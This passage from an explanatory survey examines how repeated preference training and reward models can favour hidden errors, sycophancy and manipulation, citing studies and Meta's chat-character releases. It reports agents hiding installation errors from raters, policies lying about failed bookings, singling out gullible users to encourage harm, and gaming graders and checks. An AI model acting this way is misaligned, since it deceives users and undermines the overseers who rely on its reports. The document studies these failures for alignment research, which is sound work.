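Rounds in the toy model don't correspond to rounds at a company. In the earlier example of padded answers, one round multiplied the odds by 2.7, almost as much as 20 toy rounds. The toy model also assumes that each round builds on the previous one, which doesn't fully hold for companies that restart from the base model, as Meta did with Llama 2. It only changes the proportions of existing outputs, whereas a real policy may learn the correct answer or invent a new kind of error.

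More general proofs support the basic mechanism. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that when developers repeatedly retrain a model on outputs that people selected, the expected reward rises and its variance collapses. "Reward" here means whatever guided the selection, so the theorem guarantees that approval rises but not that accuracy does. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study the case where people's preferences change along with the outputs. If all the training data comes from user-selected outputs, whichever option has an initial advantage eventually dominates. Mixing in enough reference data leads to a single outcome that doesn't depend on the starting point. This would help with hidden errors only if someone had checked the reference data by a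 better method than the raters used.

### Why a wrong answer can win more approval than a correct one

One reason is that raters often see only part of what the policy did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this situation, which they call partial observability. Let $t(s)$ be the true value of a run $s$, meaning everything that happened while the policy carried out a task. Let $h(s)$ be the value that a rater expects after seeing the visible part. The rater's overestimate and underestimate are

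$$E^+(s)=\max\big(0,\;h(s)-t(s)\big),\qquad E^-(s)=\max\big(0,\;t(s)-h(s)\big)$$

The analysis averages both quantities over a policy's runs and compares the policy with a reference policy, such as the one that is truly best. It defines two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the policy by more than they overestimate the reference, and the policy looks better to them.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the policy by less than they underestimate the reference, but its true value is lower. The policy has spent effort on making a good impression at the expense of the task.

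Neither definition depends on the policy's intent. Lang and colleagues consider the case where the same run always looks the same to raters. They prove that a policy that is best by the raters' judgments but not truly best must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly best policy that raters would rank lower. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more labels from the same viewpoint doesn't prevent these failures.

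In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then a software package called CUDA, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a short command that discards error messages. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose that a visible failure is worth −5 to the rater, a hidden failure −6 and a skipped installation 0. A silent log could mean either of the last two. A rater who considers them equally likely values the silent log at −3 and prefers it to an honest error message at −5. The agent therefore gains approval by hiding a failure, even though this makes the true result worse. A rater who is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure prefers the error message. In a simulation of the example, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion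 the theory predicted.

Suspicious raters can cause a different problem, called overjustification. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a rater who distrusts silence teaches the agent to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues also tried accounting for the rater's limited view in the reward learning. This produced the best policy in three of four test cases. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors because the rater's choices were consistent with more than one set of values.

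An error can also win approval in full view if it is what the rater wants to hear. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which training makes this more common. Let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. In the idealized solution of the KL-penalized objective, training from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$ changes the frequency of agreement by

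$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The denominator is positive, so agreement becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive among the starting policy's responses. With light optimization, this means that agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. With heavier optimization, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even if agreeing responses score lower on average. Training has little agreement to amplify if the starting policy almost never agrees with the false belief.

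The toy model follows the same rule, with approval rates as the weights. Hidden errors became more common at first because raters approved them more often than the average of all other outputs, including the visibly wrong ones. Once the visibly wrong outputs were gone, hidden errors could become more common only if raters approved them more often than correct answers.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the raters. Only pairs in which one response agrees and the other corrects can create it. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins. This average can be negative even if the agreeing response wins most of the time. Suppose that it wins 60% of the time in nine of ten equally common kinds of pair, but 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is blatant. The average log-odds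 are then $(9\times0.405-4.595)/10$, or about −0.09, so training reduces agreement because the raters' consistent rejection of the blatant cases outweighs their mild approval of the others.

To measure how often reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several responses, choosing from a larger set increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

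These scores came from reward models, so part of the gap may be reward-model error that fresh labels would fix. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. If they are right, this could affect production systems such as Llama 2, because Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts.

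### Targeted manipulation, round by round

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a training loop that collected new feedback in every round. It had no learned reward model, because simulated users rated the policy directly. Each round had four steps:

1. The current policy talked with simulated users. The first policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety.
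2. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The experimenters treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.
4. They trained the policy on these examples with a method that doesn't need preference pairs, and used the new policy in the next round.

The starting policy behaved well in nearly all situations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one task, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that users couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the policy admitted the error, and it learned to report a successful booking, talk the user out of the trip or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use when users wanted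 support for such behavior.

Most people wouldn't reward such encouragement, so the experimenters repeated the therapy task with only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. When 2% of users were gameable, the policy still learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and acted appropriately with nearly everyone else. It identified gameable users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent. In a later test where half the users were gameable, a difference in favorite color was enough to identify them. When the notes and opening messages were identical, the policy had to identify gameable users during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of those with others.

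Average approval can therefore be a poor guide to what training will produce, because a policy that can tell users apart doesn't have to please them all with the same behavior. Random checks may also miss the problem. If 2% of users are affected, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no affected users.

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. The added data had little effect on the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, but it improved the policy's scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would have thought the policy was safer than it was.

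They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but no version worked best across all tasks. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter recognized most of the openly harmful conversations, but the policy could still become harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch.

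The booking result is the closest experimental match to the selection argument, because a check removed one fault and training replaced it with a less noticeable one. But real booking tools don't fail every time, and the researchers acknowledge that parts of their simulation were unrealistic. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not measure how often it does. Real users can also reward the wrong thing, as the GPT-4o sycophancy incident suggests.

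Paid annotators are harder to target. The policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Williams and colleagues point out an exception for annotators who talk with the model themselves, as in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, because those conversations can reveal who is judging.

### Making hidden faults visible

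The robot-hand problem went away when people could see depth, and similar changes can help with text. One is to show raters a simulated outcome before they rate, as Liang and colleagues did. A sales pitch can raise a customer's expectations, but it can't improve a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on the pitch, so exaggeration no longer raises the rating. Policies trained only on shopping conversations also became more truthful on a general benchmark when customers had seen the outcomes, and less truthful than the original model when they hadn't.

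Jain and colleagues tested how much an AI checker could help with factual claims. The checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. They compared it with human raters on 1,918 sentences.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual raters without help | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters without help | 80.6% |
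| AI checker alone | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with its least confident cases decided by a majority of raters | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters shown the checker's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Human raters helped because they made different mistakes from the checker. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3%.

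Showing raters search results and quotations raised their individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on uncertain cases where the checker's verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong. A confident AI critique can thus persuade raters to accept an error they would otherwise have caught. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made no clear difference.

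The benefit also disappeared as raters gained practice. In a later test, raters from the same pool reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set without assistance, and the quotations no longer helped on the uncertain cases. Showing raters the full AI output, including its verdict and confidence level, now lowered their accuracy. Annotators who have worked on one product for months may therefore gain less from such tools than new annotators.

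Jain and colleagues didn't train a policy on these improved judgments. The sentences came from ordinary Gemini responses, not from a model that had learned to get past this checking system. Such a model might exploit the kinds of errors found in the 8.7% of sentences that were still misjudged, and the error rate could be higher after optimization.

Expert audits also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could find errors planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They also often recognized a problem without changing their own ratings, and only changed ratings would affect training.

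A catch rate of 44% could still be very useful in repeated training. In the toy model, raters with that catch rate would approve 56% of hidden errors, compared with 90% of correct answers. Starting from one hidden error for every seven correct answers, hidden errors would fall to about 1.3% of outputs after five rounds. But this assumes raters are equally likely to catch every hidden error. If they caught half of the errors 78% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average would still be 44%. The easier half would almost disappear, but raters would approve the harder half as often as correct answers, and those errors would still make up 6.7% of outputs after five rounds. An audit should therefore report which kinds of error it misses, because the average catch rate doesn't show which errors will remain after repeated training.

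For some tasks, such as programming problems with full unit tests, a developer can avoid relying on raters' judgment. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "crisp" and contrast them with tasks that lack clear criteria and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways. They argue that more direct human feedback isn't enough for tasks of the second kind, so developers must either break the work into parts that people can judge or rely on training on easier tasks to carry over.

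Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields, later experiments or real-world failures reveal mistakes that reviewers missed. A traveler given a false booking confirmation will find out at the airport, and a company that traces the traveler's complaint back to the conversation can use the complaint as a label. But users who never learn that the plausible advice they followed was wrong will not report it.

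## How model size, label count and length of optimization change the result

Production systems use larger policies, larger reward models and more labels than most experiments, and they often optimize for longer. Larger reward models and more labels reduce reward-model error, while longer optimization exploits the remaining error. Results for larger policies conflict, because a more capable policy is better both at finding flaws in its reward and at doing the task properly.

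Most experiments that vary model size use a gold reward instead of human raters. The evidence about rater error therefore comes mainly from studies of sycophancy and persuasion, which usually compare finished models.

### Reward model size

The 2022 formula $R(d)=d(a-b\log d)$ came from experiments in which Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model and kept everything else fixed. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 labels from the 6-billion-parameter gold model, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. They also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, where the reward model picks the best of $n$ responses and the policy itself doesn't change. That gave a second formula:

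$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The team chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then checked its predictions up to $n=60{,}000$.

With reinforcement learning, the same $a$ fitted every reward model, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Since $b$ mostly reflects errors on unfamiliar responses, larger reward models stayed reliable further from their training data. In the earlier example, with $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the gold reward peaks at a KL distance of about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79. If a larger reward model lowers $b$ to 0.3, the peak moves to about 106 nats and the gain rises to 3.09.

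Anthropic's 2022 test, which used one reward model to train the policy and another to check it, supports the same conclusion. The researchers tested policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Checking models of all seven sizes then scored every policy.

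The training and checking scores eventually diverged in all cases, but larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter model. Larger checking models also distinguished good policies from bad ones more clearly. However, most of the preference pairs came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small policies' responses were unlike most of those the reward models were trained on.

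The benefit of a larger reward model continues even when it is larger than the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. AI judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters compared pairs of new stories throughout training. The judges stayed fixed, and a 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold reward. In a fit to 16 runs, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for judges that answered directly and 116 for judges that reasoned first.

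A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poorer predictor of policy quality than its size. Such a test set contains none of the stories that the policy will learn to write. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on the test set at every size, yet policies trained against them reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another experiment, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

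A larger reward model isn't necessarily more robust than a smaller one from a different family either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models, of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs containing a good response and one altered to exploit the reward model. The models' average rates of ranking the good response higher ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, and the largest model did worse than a 3-billion-parameter one in most categories. Some did worse than chance on "hedge stripping", the removal of a response's qualifications, and one 3-billion-parameter model ranked the good response higher in only 21% of those pairs. In the grapefruit example, such a model would tend to rank the confident answer higher whatever its raters thought.

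### Number of labels

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels, mainly with a 12-million-parameter reward model. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more labels, and larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many labels raised the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same labels did not change it. They found no simple formula for the effect of label count.

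Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat optimization as choosing the best from a set of random draws. Suppose that the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a share $p$ of all responses would suit a given prompt. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The best of $n$ normal draws is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, so the labels limit how much a policy can gain. The KL distance $K$ limits it too, because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't become very selective. Together, the two limits give

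$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues prove that, with suitable comparisons and starting policy, training can come within a constant factor of this limit. For large $M$, the limit is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(pM)\}}$. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the label count, because a smaller $K$ wastes labels and a larger one risks overoptimization.

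The table shows what the simplified formula gives if every response could suit every prompt ($p=1$).

| Number of labels | Useful KL distance | Largest gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.4 nats | 3.6 |
| 10,000 (about as many human labels as NVIDIA used for Nemotron-4) | 9.2 nats | 4.3 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 nats | 5.0 |
| 1.4 million (Llama 2) | 14.2 nats | 5.3 |

Going from 10,000 labels to 1.4 million raises the limit by only 24%. Extra labels raise it more if each one is relevant to fewer prompts. With $p=0.001$, the same increase in labels raises the limit by 77%.

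To test the formula, the team had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, all written by one 4-billion-parameter policy. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, varying the number of labels, $M$. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and the team recorded the highest gold reward it reached. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

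The evidence for strongly diminishing returns is therefore good, but the exact curve is less certain. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest reward model and fitted slightly better than the square root when about a third of the labels were noisy. For the two larger models, the square root fitted significantly better on noise-free labels.

The theory gives a rule for how far to optimize with a given number of labels, which Gao and colleagues didn't have in 2022. Their 2,000-label threshold also no longer seems to apply, since reward models trained on as few as 600 labels fit the same curve. These reward models started from much more recent language models, which probably need fewer examples to learn a preference. The theory doesn't replace the 2022 curves, though, because it predicts that the gain levels off once the labels run out, whereas real gold rewards can fall.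 They can fall because a reward model trained on too little data may be misleading as well as uninformative.

The new law also applies less directly to a company that collects labels every week. Aouad and colleagues never trained a policy or used human labels. Their theory assumes that someone chooses all the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, but at such a company, a policy trained on earlier labels writes the pairs for later rounds. Five rounds of 60,000 labels could therefore be more useful than 300,000 labels on the first policy's responses.

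More labels can also strengthen a policy's unwanted behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a model with DPO on random samples of a preference dataset. Sycophancy grew with the number of pairs, at roughly the same rate as the model learned the preferences in general. The model needed at least 75,000 pairs to become as sycophantic as one trained on the full dataset. Small experiments may therefore miss behavior that appears in full-sized training. Filtering is also hard because many pairs each contribute a little. Removing over 70% of the dataset left the sycophancy unchanged.

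### Distance optimized

KL distances are hard to compare between methods. For Llama 3, the reward model picked the best of 10 to 30 responses, which by the formula above is a distance of only 1.4 to 2.4 nats. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance for a similar gain in reward, so a run that reaches 100 nats hasn't necessarily exploited its reward model 40 times as much. For the same reason, a developer can't use the distances in the table above to decide when to stop a reinforcement learning run.

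In the 2022 experiments without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps about doubled $d$ in the formula. Adding a penalty slowed this growth but didn't change the gold reward at a given KL distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

How much optimization is too much depends on the quality of the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looked at the rubric criteria that a policy had newly met according to its AI grader, and measured the share that all three reference judges rejected. Over training on medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had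 lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

A long run against a small reward model may collapse when a production run of the same length would not. Problems in production runs can also go unnoticed for longer, because the collapse that would prompt someone to investigate happens later or not at all.

### Policy size

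Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model's flaws noticeably sooner. It started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was also nearly the same. These results held with both a 12-million-parameter reward model and a 3-billion-parameter one.

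Two sizes, only a factor of five apart, are weak evidence for a general rule. Gao and colleagues call for tests of more sizes and advise caution about extrapolating their laws. They tested no policies capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model, and they expect that the laws may fail for such policies.

The rubric study extends the comparison to larger models and finds the same result. Under the weak grader, the reference judges rejected about 39% of newly credited criteria at the start of training and about 25 percentage points more at the end, whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. All three policies seem to have been able to find the grader's mistakes, which included giving credit for half of a two-part requirement.

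Larger models were less prone to overoptimization in DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The smallest moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The smaller models also relied more on length as a sign of quality. But DPO has no separate reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger model of the preferences, which may explain the benefit.

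More worryingly, Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering. The two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. The largest policy still had the highest peak, so a developer who stopped training in time would prefer it. With judges that answered directly, larger policies simply did better.

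*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an older reason to expect that larger models can do worse under a flawed reward. The researchers trained small neural networks in four simulated environments with nine flawed rewards, and varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly past a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the networks were rewarded for average speed, although the goal was short journeys. Smaller networks let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept average speed high but left that car stuck.

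Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes in behavior phase transitions. A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen no warning. The rewards were fixed formulas with no raters or learned reward model, and the networks weren't language models, so the sizes at which behavior changed don't carry over to RLHF. But the experiment shows that policies of two sizes can behave alike while a policy of a third size behaves differently.

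Newer studies of language models have found more exploitation in larger or stronger models in some cases and less in others. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that models exploited a flawed evaluator at a rate of 8% with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% with 7 billion and 65% with 14 billion. But *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding agents had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Almost all the agents passed the visible tests, but the weaker agents' code failed the hidden ones more often. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less exploitation in larger models, though some exploitation remained at 32 billion parameters even with an improved reward.

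These results are consistent with each other if the effect of capability depends on whether the policy needs skill to do the task or to exploit the flaw. Extra capability helps the policy do the task as intended when the task is hard and the flaw is easy to exploit. If exploiting the flaw takes skill, as on the highway ramp, a more capable policy is more likely to succeed at it. Size may matter very little when both are easy.

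*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of model size, because the models also differ in training, architecture and prompts. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tools in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of the same size given further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

### Sycophancy and persuasion in larger models

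*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in 2022 Perez and colleagues generated tests automatically and found that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer.

Recent measurements disagree on whether larger models are more sycophantic. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) studied small models that score images and found that the larger ones were less sycophantic (a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size). *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) found that most of the image-reading models it tested became more sycophantic as size increased. In *SyPS* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model was the least sensitive to social cues in the prompt, but models of 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely.

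*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that larger models gave up correct answers less often when a user disagreed, but when they did give one up, they tended to become more confident in the wrong answer than smaller models did. A rater would then see fewer mistakes, but each would be harder to spot because the model would show less hesitation.

Studies may disagree partly because they count different behaviors as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models largely did not drop an answer after the user objected, but every post-trained model did. Preference training therefore can't be the original source of all sycophancy, and a change in sycophancy with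 model size may not reflect how the model responded to its reward.

Model size has a clearer effect on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models changed people's political opinions more when post-training was the same, although differences in post-training could easily outweigh differences in size. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also found that larger models were more persuasive, but it tested them on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rather than people.

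An experiment with a simulated rater could find a lot of persuasion or almost none, depending on which model plays the rater. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) paired models of 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters from one family as persuader and listener. The 7-billion-parameter listener changed its beliefs most, and the 14-billion-parameter listener hardly changed its beliefs, whichever model was arguing. When the listener was the smallest model, the largest persuader did slightly worse than the smallest persuader.

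### Why smaller reward-model error can coexist with more convincing mistakes

The scaling laws describe reward-model error, while studies of persuasion and sycophancy provide evidence about rater error. A larger reward model can reduce reward-model error while a larger policy increases rater error.

Experiments with a gold reward would miss this, because a wrong answer that the gold model rates highly counts as an improvement. They can miss even an obvious fault. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line when its gold rating was highest. Anyone who read ten of them would have noticed the repetition, but the gold judge received only two stories at a time.

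A larger reward model that predicts raters' preferences more accurately can increase rater-fooling. In the earlier example, raters preferred the confident wrong answer about grapefruit juice 70 times in 100. Suppose that a policy starts out giving that answer half the time. If the reward model misses the raters' preference, optimization leaves the share at 50%, but if it learns the preference exactly, optimization with a penalty weight of 1 raises the share to 70%.

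However, larger reward models may also correct some of their raters' mistakes. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs, labeled by votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Larger models and more data steadily improved detection of planted factual errors and of answers that were well written but incomplete or off topic. They didn't improve prediction of subjective preferences, partly because style affected the models' scores less, while some of the human and AI judges favored longer or richer answers.

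A large reward model may have learned in pretraining that grapefruit juice is dangerous with simvastatin. If raters get such questions wrong at random, that information could help the model score the correct answer higher, but if they consistently prefer the wrong answer, the labels train the model against what it learned. Anthropic's 2022 reward models failed on a similar case. Given two responses to a question about US presidential elections, they strongly preferred a fluent account with subtle mistakes to an admission of not knowing the answer. People at Anthropic had written both responses, so the reward models may have failed because the text was unfamiliar, not because they had learned that raters prefer confident answers.

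Larger policies have the advantage of making fewer mistakes. If a policy is wrong on a share $e$ of questions and raters accept a share $f$ of its wrong answers, then a share $e\times f$ of all its answers are both wrong and accepted. In the 2024 reading task, raters accepted about 65% of wrong answers after training with the task-specific reward. That share can't rise above 100%, so a model that cut its errors by more than 35% on the same questions would fool raters less often overall, however persuasive it became. In programming, where raters accepted 48%, errors would have to fall by more than 52% to guarantee the same result.

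This guarantee applies only if the questions stay the same. Harder prompts, like those Meta requested as Llama 3 improved, keep the error rate up and may raise the share of errors that raters accept. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) argued that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate model output without help. Wen and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter policies, so the false positive rate of larger policies trained the same way is unknown.

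Replacing human raters with large AI judges may not stop models from learning to fool their raters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favor models like themselves. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that training against an AI judge that has no reference answer can make wrong answers more convincing without making the policy more accurate. These answers can also fool judges from other model families, so a second judge may not catch them.

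## Evidence of exploitation in deployed systems trained over many rounds

Several companies have described what went wrong when they trained deployed models on approval from users or paid annotators. Annotators follow written guidelines and choose between two responses to the same prompt, while users follow no guidelines, usually see one response at a time and rarely react to it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users attached a heart, the "Love" reaction, to only about 0.1% of messages from Meta AI, Meta's general assistant.

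Different faults fool annotators and users. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit. An annotator has no stake in the answer, but doesn't know the lease and won't learn how the dispute ended. The tenant knows the lease and may eventually find out whether the advice was right, but would like to hear that the landlord is wrong. So evidence that users reward flattery doesn't show that annotators do, and evidence that annotators accept false arguments about passages they have skimmed doesn't show that programmers will accept code that crashes.

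The format of the feedback seems to matter less. Han and colleagues randomly kept one response from each pair in Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons and labeled it good if it had won and bad if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples.

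Differences in who reacts, and when, cause more problems. Nie and colleagues studied thumbs-up reactions to Meta's chat characters and found that users often ignored a clarifying question and rewarded the concrete answer that came later. This taught reward models to favor long answers over questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed so much between types of chat, such as romantic role-play and image requests, that a reward model could predict reactions by recognizing the type. Meta therefore used predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate responses for fine-tuning.

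### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

The training cycle for those characters had five steps:

1. Meta collected conversations with the current version from users and internal testers, removed private or unsafe material, and thinned out near-duplicates. No character could supply more than 3% of the conversations.
2. Annotators ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor responses.
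3. Meta trained two kinds of 70-billion-parameter reward model, one that scored single responses and one that compared two. Only the first guided reinforcement learning, but both helped evaluate the result.
4. The policy started from Llama 3.1 70B. Meta fine-tuned it on data that included high-scoring responses to recent prompts, applied a small amount of DPO for safety and style, and then ran reinforcement learning.
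5. After offline tests, Meta compared the new version with the current one on randomly chosen live users for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic for each.

The table gives results for the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024. Breadth again measures how often users engaged, and depth measures how much. The win rate is how often the reward model preferred the new version's response to the previous version's.

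| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September 2024) | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September 2024) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October 2024) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November 2024) | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
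| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (February 2025) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March 2025) | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their figures show that six did, because breadth fell slightly for version 8 and depth fell for version 12. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains on both measures. Not all of the improvement came from better preference training. Letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, and letting the characters offer images unprompted was the main reason for the 2.1% gain in version 10. But the large gains in versions 11, 13 and 14 are good evidence that a company can keep training on annotators' preferences for more than a year without the product collapsing.

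Before the launch, annotators also compared each version with the one before it. Over six versions, they preferred the new one 51.3% of the time on average, while the reward model scored it higher 56.3% of the time. Ordinary disagreement between the reward model and annotators can account for the whole gap, so it may not be evidence of exploitation. If the reward model matches annotators' choices on 60% of pairs, regardless of which version it scores higher, then annotators should choose the new version in $0.563\times0.6+0.437\times0.4$, or 51.3%, of comparisons. The reward models' accuracy on interactive chats was in that range.

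### The failure of version 12

The reward model gave version 12 a win rate of 70.7% on user prompts, the highest of any version, but 43.7% on internal prompts, where the previous version won more often. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%) and breadth didn't change. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy toward responses that the reward model scored unreliably, and had overfitted the policy to the user traffic that supplied the reward model's training data.

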